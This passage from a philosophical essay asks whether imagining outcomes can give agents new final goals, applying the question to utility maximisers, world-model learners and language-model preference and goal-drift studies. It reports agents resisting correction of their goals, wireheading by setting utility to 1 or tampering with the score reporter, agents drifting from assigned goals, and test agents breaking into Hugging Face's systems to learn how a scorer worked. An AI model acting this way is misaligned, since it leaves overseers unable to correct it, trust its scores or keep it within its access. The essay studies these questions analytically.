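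Suppose instead that nearly everyone came to want whichever activity they had drawn, whatever their earlier tastes. A sceptic who claimed these desires were latent all along would have to credit each participant with about thirty of them, which is hard to believe. But people who come to want almost anything they picture are suggestible, much as Owen's family hoped he would be. The result would be good evidence that imagining can create final desires with no particular source in the person, but also a reason to doubt that the participants reached those desires by deliberating.

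## Simulated outcomes in machines with a fixed goal

When a person comes to want something after picturing it, we can rarely check whether they wanted it all along. Some machines are easier to inspect because their designers write down the machine's goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, describe the usual approach, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the "standard model". Engineers build an optimising machine, give it an objective and let it run. The objective is often a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the machine prefers it.

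The machine chooses by working out an expected utility for each action it could take:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the machine takes action a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The machine takes the action with the highest total. Simulating an action in detail first may improve its estimates of P, but does not change U, which only scores the predicted outcomes.

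### The stamp collector

Suppose a machine's utility function counts the stamps it will own at the end of the year. Plan A is to bid for a collector's albums, with an 80% chance of getting 100 stamps and otherwise none, so its expected utility is 80. Plan B is to buy 70 stamps from a dealer who certainly has them. The machine prefers A. Then it simulates the auction, including a rival who tends to arrive late and bid high, and its estimate of the chance of winning falls to 50%. Plan A's expected utility falls to 50, so the machine switches to B.

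The machine has given up an instrumental goal, winning the auction, but it values stamps as much as before. The change therefore only superficially resembles the villager losing his enthusiasm for the resort. Simulation can also give the machine new instrumental goals. If it discovered that a retired postman with 300 stamps sells only to people who play chess with him, it would start learning chess.

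If the machine simulates a meadow in June, the simulation scores 0 because the meadow contains no stamps. Adding the orchids, the bees and the smell of the grass leaves the score at 0. Smith's answer to his puzzle about imagination relied on the pleasure people take in what they picture, and this machine takes no such pleasure. Vividness makes no difference either, since a stamp adds one to the score whether it is simulated in full colour or as an entry in a list. Even a machine built on Dietrich and List's model, in which simulation could make new properties salient, would keep the same underlying ranking of properties.

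The mathematics doesn't require the utility function U to stay fixed. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who is puzzled that decision theorists have neglected the possibility of updating U and leaving the probabilities alone. But the formula for expected utility provides no way to tell when such an update would be an improvement.

### Letting the machine choose a new goal

Suppose the machine can rewrite its own utility function and considers replacing the stamp function with one that gives a point for every acre of meadow. If it keeps the stamp function, it will end the year with 70 stamps. If it switches, it will spend the money on land and seed, and end with 200 acres of meadow and no stamps.

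| | Result | Scored by the present function | Scored by the function it would then have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the stamp goal | 70 stamps | 70 | 70 |
| Switch to meadows | 200 acres | 0 | 200 |

The machine should refuse to switch if outcomes are scored by its present function, but it should switch if each outcome is scored by the function it would have afterwards. The second method compares stamps with acres, so its result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the meadow function gave one point for every ten acres, switching would score only 20 and the machine would keep collecting stamps.

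Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved general results about machines in this position. In their model, an agent acts at each step and can also choose its utility function for the next step, or directly choose its next policy (its rule for choosing actions). Let u₁ be the original utility function, u₂ the function at the second step, and so on, and let h₁, h₂ and so on be the history of actions and observations up to each step. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utilities count for less.

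What they call a hedonistic agent scores each stretch of history by the function it will have by then:

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

A realistic agent scores everything by the function it has now, and takes into account how a change would affect what it does later:

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a function that gives every situation a score of 1. If γ is 0.9, this guarantees a total of 10, the highest possible, whatever happens in the world. The agent has no special reason to choose meadows over stamps, because this function scores at least as well as one that favors either. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it set its utility to 1 permanently by typing a command instead of a move. A hedonistic agent would type the command, but a realistic agent would keep looking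 for good moves because it would foresee that its later self would play badly after the change.

They also describe an ignorant agent, which scores the future by its present utility function but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now even if it modifies itself. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may damage its own goal by accident, like someone who tidies a fuse box without knowing what the fuses do.

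If a realistic agent starts out acting optimally by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function in the situations it actually reaches. It may still rewrite itself to run faster. Hibbard had shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues strengthened this result by allowing the agent to break ties in any way.

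The theorem doesn't show that the original goal was good, or rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the score. A realistic agent will also resist designers who try to correct a badly written function. If its designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will have a reason to stop the learning. So if simulating meadows could alter its function, a realistic stamp collector would have a reason not to simulate them.

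People face a similar choice between standards, as Owen did when he approved at midnight of a desire he would have rejected that morning. In these machines, the value function specifies which version of the agent is the judge. This makes their behaviour predictable, but it doesn't show that the present self is the right judge for a person.

### The orthogonality thesis and goal preservation

The stamp collector could be far cleverer than any human and still care only about stamps. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) makes the general claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at finding means to ends. He thinks the thesis gains support from Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action, but that it doesn't depend on that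 view.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as impractical theoretical designs and as physical machines. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from this possibility to a much stronger claim about how likely hostile machines are. The thesis also doesn't settle whether a machine's goal will stay the same over time.

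Bostrom, building on work by Steve Omohundro, argues separately that a machine will tend to keep its final goals. In a passage quoted in Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), he reasons that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them, so it has an instrumental reason now to prevent changes to its final goals. The stamp collector rejects meadows for this reason.

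A machine's instrumental reason to keep its goal can be outweighed. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that maximises paperclips. A more powerful machine, which can read its source code, captures it and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying produces more paperclips, so on standard theories of rational choice the machine rewrites its goal.

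The machine now has a new final goal, which it adopted by sound reasoning from its old one. But it did so for the advantages of having the new goal, like the convalescent who works up an appetite on his doctor's advice. Its reasons had nothing to do with what ecosystems are like, and picturing a wetland played no part in its decision.

The two claims make different assumptions about how a machine stores its goals. Orthogonality requires only that, for almost any goal, some possible design combines it with great ability. The easiest design to imagine keeps the utility function separate from the predictions, so that engineers can replace the utility function without changing the predictions. A self-driving car's objective seems separable in this way, since the same car could be given the goal of knocking over every stop sign in a district. The thesis doesn't require every intelligent machine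 to be built like this.

To preserve its goal, a machine must also have a goal definite enough that it can determine whether a future version of itself would share it. It must be able to predict what would change the goal, and it must evaluate those changes by its current goal, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents do. The argument also covers only changes that the machine chooses. If a system stores its goal and what it has learned about the world in the same machinery, ordinary learning might alter the goal without the system ever evaluating the change.

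### Learning from imagined sequences

The stamp collector uses simulation to choose between plans. Machines can also use it for practice, which researchers call learning in imagination. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the Dreamer family of systems does this. A Dreamer system learns a world model, which predicts the results of an action. It then practises on sequences that the model generates, without having to try every action in the real environment. An "actor", or policy, chooses the actions, and a "critic" estimates how much reward will follow from each situation.

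Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They report that it was the first system to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft after learning only from recordings of play, with no practice in the game itself. Obtaining diamonds can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

| Part of Dreamer 4 | What it does | What it learns from |
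|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the next frames of video | Recorded video, some of it with recorded actions |
| Reward model | Predicts the reward for a given task | Recorded rewards |
| Policy | Chooses actions | Recorded actions, then imagined sequences |
| Value estimate | Predicts total future reward | Imagined sequences |

In the last phase of training, only the policy and the value estimate change. The world model generates a sequence, the reward model assigns a reward to each step, and the system works backwards from the end to calculate what each step was worth. In the textbook's notation, slightly simplified,

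R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v_{t+1} + λR_{t+1}],

where r_t is the predicted reward at step t, v_{t+1} is the value estimate for the next situation, R_{t+1} is the worth calculated for the next step, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how far to rely on the rest of the imagined sequence. Suppose a step brings no reward itself, the next situation has an estimated value of 10, and the rest of the sequence comes to 20. With γ at 0.997 and λ at 0.95, the step is worth about 19.4. If the system had estimated only 15, things went better than expected, and training makes the chosen action more likely. Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the difference here and ignores its size.

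This resembles how people came to like Sally by imagining her being kind to them. In both cases, imagined events change a learned value, and an existing standard determines which events count as good. In Dreamer 4, that standard is the reward model, which doesn't change while the system practises, so imagining only teaches the system which situations lead to reward.

Could the value estimate come to work as a goal in its own right? It already guides training towards things that bring no immediate reward. Each imagined sequence is cut off at some point, and the value estimate at the last step stands in for the rewards that would have followed. If diamonds usually follow once the player has an iron pickaxe, situations with a pickaxe get high estimates, and training favours getting one even when the sequence ends before any diamond appears.

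The pickaxe is still only a means, like the gardener's fence. If engineers changed the reward model so that diamonds earned nothing, and training continued, the estimate for pickaxes should fall and the policy should eventually stop making them. If training had already finished, changing the reward model would make no difference to the policy, because it would then choose actions without the value estimate. It might go on making pickaxes that no longer had a use.

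That could be a habit, like the one Cohon's man with the packed lunch has. It would look more like a goal if the system found new ways to get pickaxes whenever the old ones failed. Even then, getting pickaxes would have begun as a means to getting diamonds and continued after it stopped serving that purpose, as a miser still loves money after losing interest in anything he could buy. This is a way of gaining a final goal, but it isn't what happened to the accountant, who never wanted the choir as a means to anything.

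Imagined practice could also go wrong if the reward model predicted a high reward for an unfamiliar scene that the real game never rewards. The policy would then learn to seek out that scene. The resulting behaviour would be new, but the process that led to it would be unsound because it would rest on a mistake like the petrol drinker's.

### Whether knowledge of the world can change a goal

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, rejects the idea that a rational machine will never change its final goal, but he accepts that two common objections to that idea are inconclusive. The first is that human beings change their ultimate goals, so machines might too. Defenders answer that evolution left people with a jumble of conflicting motives, so they never had a single final goal to change. The second is that it seems unintelligent to turn the universe into paperclips without ever asking whether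 that is worth doing. Bostrom answers that a machine needn't share our sense of what is absurd.

Totschnig's own objection is that a machine's goal depends on how the machine understands the world. Part of the objection concerns what the goal means, which he illustrates with an example from Petersen. If a paperclip maximiser has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it, are the bent wires it keeps making still paperclips?

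Simulation could raise this kind of question for the stamp collector. The machine might simulate a planet covered in small gummed rectangles, with no letters and no post offices. If its function counts gummed rectangles of a certain size, the planet scores extremely well. But if its designers defined the goal in terms of the machine's own concept of a stamp, and that concept has changed as the machine learned about postal systems, the planet might score zero, although nobody has edited the function. This is close to Williams's constitutive solutions, which make a vague end specific.

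The example shows that learning can change how a machine acts on a goal in ways its designers didn't foresee, but it doesn't show that learning can change the goal itself from stamps to meadows. To show that, Totschnig needs his further claim that whether an agent regards its goal as *valid* also depends on how it understands the world.

Such a change is hard to make sense of because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine revises its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed to meet some standard the machine already had, and that standard looks like its real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Williams faced the same problem with the accountant, and Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, still lists it among the main philosophical difficulties in getting machines to learn values.

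Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. It is substantial enough to guide reasoning, but he thinks it is too formal to be a goal itself. A machine with a vague goal would make the goal more specific by fitting it together with everything else the machine believes and pursues. Petersen then argues that this would tend to make a superintelligence ethical, in roughly the following steps.

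1. Goals of any complexity are too hard to program in full, so a superintelligence would have to learn the details.
2. It would learn them by seeking coherence, including coherence with the goals of its future selves.
3. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor that carries on its goals.
4. The machine is itself a successor of this kind to its designers. Their goals therefore bear on what its own goal is, and a paperclip maximiser would conclude that it should make *useful* paperclips.
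5. The designers' goals are connected in turn with other people's, so the machine would end up seeking coherence among everyone's goals, which is very close to ethical reasoning.

The fourth step is doubtful. A man may learn that his parents had him so that somebody would take over the farm. He might give this some weight if he is unsure what to do with his life, but he can understand his parents perfectly and still choose another career. Coherence also seems too weak a standard to lead everyone to ethics. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering, and concedes that his own argument doesn't cover simple goals that designers could specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible from a given alloy to given measurements. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

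### Reflecting on a goal from outside it

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But a machine that escapes human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may realise it is better to lose this battle in order to win the war.

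Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that such a machine could realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing everybody would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. If it can reason about things outside the game in the first case, it seems arbitrary to assume that it can't in the second.

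Häggström answers that the machine could certainly consider the thought. Whether it would accept the thought depends on whether the thought is true, and a more intelligent machine is better at rejecting falsehoods. If "important" means important for winning at Go, then nothing is more important than winning at Go. If importance is judged by human suffering or the Ten Commandments, the machine may well agree that killing everybody would be bad by that standard, and still not care. Müller and Cannon's example of the general doesn't help them much, since she gives up the battle to win the war, which was already her goal.

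The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström replied that a machine which did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This reply rules out in advance the change Lindenfors was asking about, much like the claim that the accountant must have wanted to sing all along. Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular.

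If a machine's utility function were explicit, though, we could check its code for a clause about worthier goals. If the clause were there, Häggström would be right about that machine. If it were missing and the machine still switched goals, something other than its utility function must have been controlling what it did.

Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that objective moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that discovering them would move the agent to act. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. Murdoch and McDowell would accept something like the first claim, but McDowell's view that some people need a conversion before they can see their reasons is hard to reconcile with the second.

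The third claim is hardest to believe when applied to the stamp collector. Suppose it simulates a meadow and discovers that meadows are worth preserving. Its world model now contains another true statement, but its utility function still counts stamps. The discovery could change its choices only if its designers had made the utility function assign more utility to whatever the machine judged worthwhile. They could build such a machine, but from the start it would have had the goal of pursuing whatever it judged worthwhile.

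## Language models that reason about outcomes

The stamp collector's designers could look up its goal because they had written it down. Nobody can do that with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is a network of billions of numbers, called weights. Developers first adjust the weights until the network predicts well how a text continues, then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly. To reply to a question, the model takes all the text so far, produces the next fragment of a word, adds it to the text and repeats.

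Rewards may have shaped a language model's weights during training, but the finished model doesn't use rewards when it writes. Its output depends on its weights and the preceding text, neither of which separates facts from preferences. A page it writes about a meadow helps determine what it writes next, whereas the stamp collector's utility function scored the simulated meadow without changing. This makes it harder to say what goal a language model would be preserving, though it is not an objection to the orthogonality thesis.

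### What could count as a motivational set

Suppose a council asks an agent, a language model that can use software to carry out tasks, to get the best price for a disused quarry. While preparing the sale, it writes a long description of the quarry as a nature reserve, with swifts nesting in the rock face and orchids on the spoil heaps. It then steers the council towards a wildlife trust that has offered less than a builder has. Has the agent gained a new goal?

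That depends on what we count as the agent's motivations beforehand. The council's instruction is one candidate, but it leaves out a great deal. For example, the agent would probably refuse to forge a surveyor's report even though nobody told it to refuse.

The weights, another candidate for a language model's S, include too much. A model can continue a text in the voice of a property developer or a botanist, so with the right prompt it will favour almost anything. Counting all these dispositions would leave almost nothing outside its S, as it did with Owen Wingrave.

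A further difficulty is that describing the reserve does not change the agent's weights. If its S consists only of what is in the weights, nothing it imagines during a conversation can add to S. If S also includes the text of the conversation, the description may have added something, but so would any sentence a user typed.

The test suggested for the accountant's dispositions also helps here. By that test, a tendency belongs to the agent's S if it already shows in other situations and responds to what the object is like. Researchers can measure whether language models have any such tendencies.

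### Whether models have consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They put each question in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position. Then they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose the values that best fitted the model's answers using

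P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1.0 and 0.4 and variances of 0.18 each, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the more capable models better. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models. So a large model may contain something like a utility function, though being able to estimate utilities from its activity doesn't prove that the model uses them to choose.

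The same team tested whether language models distinguish means from ends. They wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led, with different probabilities, to two final ones. The larger the model, the more its preferences between the starting situations looked like those of someone who valued them for what they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the team substituted unrealistic probabilities.

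A consistent ranking of 500 fixed outcomes might not extend to slightly different ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tests this with seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable. A model that prefers the middle version to some unrelated outcome should prefer the more desirable versions at least as often. The paper compares every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, and counts how often a model's preference never falls as the versions become more desirable. This happened only 59.5% of the time on average across 16 model configurations, although the models put the versions of a single outcome in the right order about 97% of the time.

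The test is strict because, with 20 trials per rung, a single changed answer can produce a dip. Most of the curves rose overall, but dips were most common for religion and personal freedom and least common for outcomes about life and species. That pattern is hard to explain by noise alone, and Ajayi and her colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements among the people who wrote their training texts. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), a paper on cultural values, gives another reason for caution. It reports that models' explicit and implicit preferences both changed considerably with the format of the question.

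Someone who wants an outcome will usually do something to get it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used the same method as Mazeika's team to rank outcomes by preference for each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition. If a model's piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the pieces written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

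The models could have written better, since the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the researchers urged them to make an effort. The models also took some account of the sponsor, because their work got worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. These models seem to evaluate outcomes without being motivated by them, which is close to the mismatch that Smith's coherence requirement forbids (leaving aside whether a model can take pleasure in anything). They may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, which could be reasonable.

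A choice is better evidence of preference when the chooser faces its consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, each model chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. The models chose the smaller number more often when the items were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when they were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

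In another experiment, nearly every model preferred to answer questions that called for the kind of text it wrote when it was free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure" and doubt that training objectives explain it. The preference is stable, but it may be little more than a tendency to produce what the model was already likely to produce, which is closer to habit than to desire.

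On this evidence, language models have some tendencies steady enough to belong to an S, and many others that change with the wording. The quarry agent's interest in wildlife could be either kind.

### Three ways that reasoning could change a goal

Many models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the quarry agent describes the swifts and orchids in its reasoning, there are three ways the description could affect what the agent pursues, and they differ mainly in how long the effect lasts.

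The description can influence the rest of the conversation, because every later word depends partly on it. This influence ends with the conversation, since a new one starts from the same weights and doesn't include the description.

Agents also keep notes in files and reread them in later sessions. If the agent saves the sentence "The reserve is the better outcome", next week's session will start with that sentence, perhaps without the description that led to it. The effect lasts as long as the file does, and anyone who finds the file can delete it. In a later session, the agent might also take the sentence for an instruction from the council. It would then favour the trust because of a mistake about its task, much as the man who wanted gin reached for the petrol.

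Finally, developers can train a model further on its own reasoning. This changes the model's weights, so it can affect every later conversation, including those on unrelated subjects, until more training reverses the change.

But training a model on its own reasoning doesn't change it in any particular direction unless something selects which reasoning it learns from. If developers trained a model on an unfiltered sample of its own writing, the adjustments would roughly cancel out, because the sample would contain each kind of passage about as often as the model already produces it. A grader usually makes the selection, so the grader's standard determines which imaginings have a lasting effect on the model, as the reward model did in Dreamer 4.

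Developers could get round this by asking a model to describe the reserve, recording the recommendations it makes afterwards, and training it to give those recommendations without the description. The description would then have a lasting effect on what the model recommends. No grader would have to favour reserves, though the developers would have chosen what the model imagined. This seems to be the closest a language model can come to the accountant, who still wanted to sing after picturing one rehearsal.

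A language model's reasoning can produce its answer only if the reasoning comes first. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes two arrangements. In one, the researchers show GPT-5.4 a survey question and the answer that most members of some group gave, and it writes 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning that leads to that answer. Another model then trains on the result. In the other, the model in training writes its own reasoning before it answers, so the reasoning could have produced the answer.

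### What happens when models reason first

Ajayi and colleagues repeated their ladder test on six models with reasoning switched on and off, which shows the effect of reasoning within a conversation. The figures are the percentage of curves that never dipped.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
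| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning made the three versions of GPT-5.4 far more consistent, made little difference to two other models and made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Ajayi and colleagues think it brings out an evaluative structure the models already have rather than building a new one, since it helped most on topics where the models' preferences were already fairly orderly. This resembles the question of whether imagination reveals latent desires or creates new ones, and the evidence is again ambiguous. Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning helped most in the smallest model, which had been the least consistent, as we would expect if reasoning were supplying structure.

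Other studies find that reasoning changes the values models express, usually slightly. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) scored models on ten kinds of value from a standard psychological scheme. Reasoning before answering raised the average score for hedonism by 0.056 and for achievement by 0.047, and lowered the score for power by 0.014. It also made the models 10% to 14% less responsive to economic, normative and hierarchical cues in the prompt. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the match between the values inferred from a model's short and long answers varies with the number of arguments it writes.

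*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers were slightly further from their professed values when the models reasoned explicitly. The average distance was 0.1785 with explicit reasoning and 0.1685 without it.

Reasoning can strengthen the effect of irrelevant details on a language model's choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how far four small models favoured an option because of where it appeared in the question, with zero meaning no effect. When Llama 3.1 had to explain its reasoning first, its bias rose from 0.172 to 2.628. The bias also rose in two other models and reversed direction in Qwen 3.

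So a model might choose the first option because it comes first and still write a thoughtful paragraph in its favour. Written reasoning may not show what caused a choice. GPT-5.4 could produce plausible reasons for survey answers it hadn't chosen, and a model could do the same for an answer it was going to give anyway. If the quarry agent writes that the swifts persuaded it, we can check by deleting the swifts, rerunning it many times from the same point, and seeing whether it still favours the trust.

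These studies compare reasoning with no reasoning, but they don't compare imagining an outcome with listing facts about it. A chain of thought can weigh the builder's offer against the trust's at length without describing the quarry.

### Drift over long tasks

An agent that works for hours might drift from its assigned goal even if no one asks it to imagine anything. Arike, Donoway et al. (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as portfolio managers in a simulated stock market. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, two goals that required different shares. News stories and emails from colleagues then pressed it towards the other goal. The researchers measured drift by comparing its purchases with those of an agent under no pressure. If the unpressured agent put 80% of its budget into shares that suited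 the assigned goal and the pressured agent put in 60%, the drift was 0.2.

Drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to pursue profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain instruction to cut emissions. Telling the agents that the assigned goal was their only goal reduced drift in every case. The emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, so the pressure may have succeeded by engaging tendencies the models already had from training.

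A second experiment bears more directly on how a means becomes an end. The agents' goal was to cut emissions, but they were instructed to pursue profits first, as a temporary step, and then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the goal after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always switched properly, even after 64 rounds. The most common failure was to keep the old, polluting shares instead of selling them.

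Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the agents' context. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, the agents drifted little, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of strings. They take this as suggestive evidence that the agents were continuing a pattern. A system can write gibberish because its earlier replies were gibberish, without valuing gibberish. Likewise, an agent that holds polluting shares because it held them before may not value profit, even though its behavior looks like the miser's love of money.

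Later models resist the pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with models released in 2025, and all of them kept to the assigned goal for 30 rounds, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had drifted over the previous 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, usually further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

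Models can also pick up a goal from their own earlier actions. Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profits for 15 rounds, then rewrote its original instruction to make cutting emissions the goal. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The version that reasons before acting usually switched to cutting emissions, which suggests that reasoning can help a model follow an assigned goal as well as lead it away from one.

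These results make the route through notes more plausible, since an agent's record of its own past conduct can outweigh its current instructions. But the records contained trades, and the results can be explained without supposing that an agent came to find those trades attractive.

An unassigned aim can also be a means to an assigned one. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of Greenblatt's joint inquiry with METR, reports that the reason the agents gave most often in their reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. An unassigned aim that serves the score is not evidence of a new final goal.

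### A possible test

To test whether imagining an outcome can give a language model a new aim, researchers would have to separate the effect of imagining the outcome from the effect of getting information about it, as in the bell-ringing experiment suggested earlier for people. The design below is a proposal.

The researchers would pick thirty modest outcomes that users seldom ask about, such as restoring a particular fen or cataloguing old recordings of a dialect, and write twenty facts about each. They would randomly assign one outcome to each run of the model. In the first group of runs, the model would describe in detail what the outcome would be like, keeping to those facts. In the second, it would list the same facts at about the same length. In the third, it would write about something unrelated.

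In each run, the model would then face a choice like those that Wang and colleagues set. It could convert either 80 or 160 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and would have to do the job it chose. Only the longer job would bring about the outcome. The researchers would really have to pay for that outcome, because otherwise the model could reasonably treat the offer as fiction. Suppose the model took the longer job in 20% of runs after unrelated text, 28% after the list and 45% after the description. The facts would then account for 8 percentage points of the increase, and describing the outcome would account for another 17.

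The extra 17 points might still have an instrumental explanation. A model that has just described a restored fen may infer that the user wants one, and do the longer job to be helpful. The researchers could tell the model that a lottery picked the topic, that no user has any interest in the fen, and that its choice won't affect any score. The model might not believe this, so they could also tell half of each group that the fen will be restored whatever the model does. A system that wants the fen restored would then have no reason to convert 80 extra temperatures. If it converts them anyway, it is probably just continuing the theme of its description.

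They would repeat the choice later in the same conversation, after a long stretch of other work, and again in a new conversation that starts with the model's own notes. A new conversation without notes should show no effect, since the weights haven't changed, so any effect there would mean the experiment had a fault. For the last repetition, the developers would first train a copy of the model on the first group's choices, with the descriptions removed. This copy would face different jobs and different ways of helping the fen, to rule out simple imitation.

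Asking the clerk whether he cared about keeping ships safe might have created the concern. Language models have an advantage over people here, because researchers can question one copy of a model about wetlands and test another copy that was never asked. If untouched copies already gave up something for wildlife in other settings, describing the fen probably directed an existing general preference toward a particular place. If they didn't, and the trained copy kept working for the fen and refused to exchange it for the dialect recordings, there would be a much stronger case that the model had acquired a new final goal.

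A few of the thirty outcomes should be dull, such as repainting the lines in an unused car park. If the model describes both the car park and the fen accurately and will then do as much extra work for one as for the other, its choices don't depend on what the outcomes are like, and the act of describing them has swayed it.
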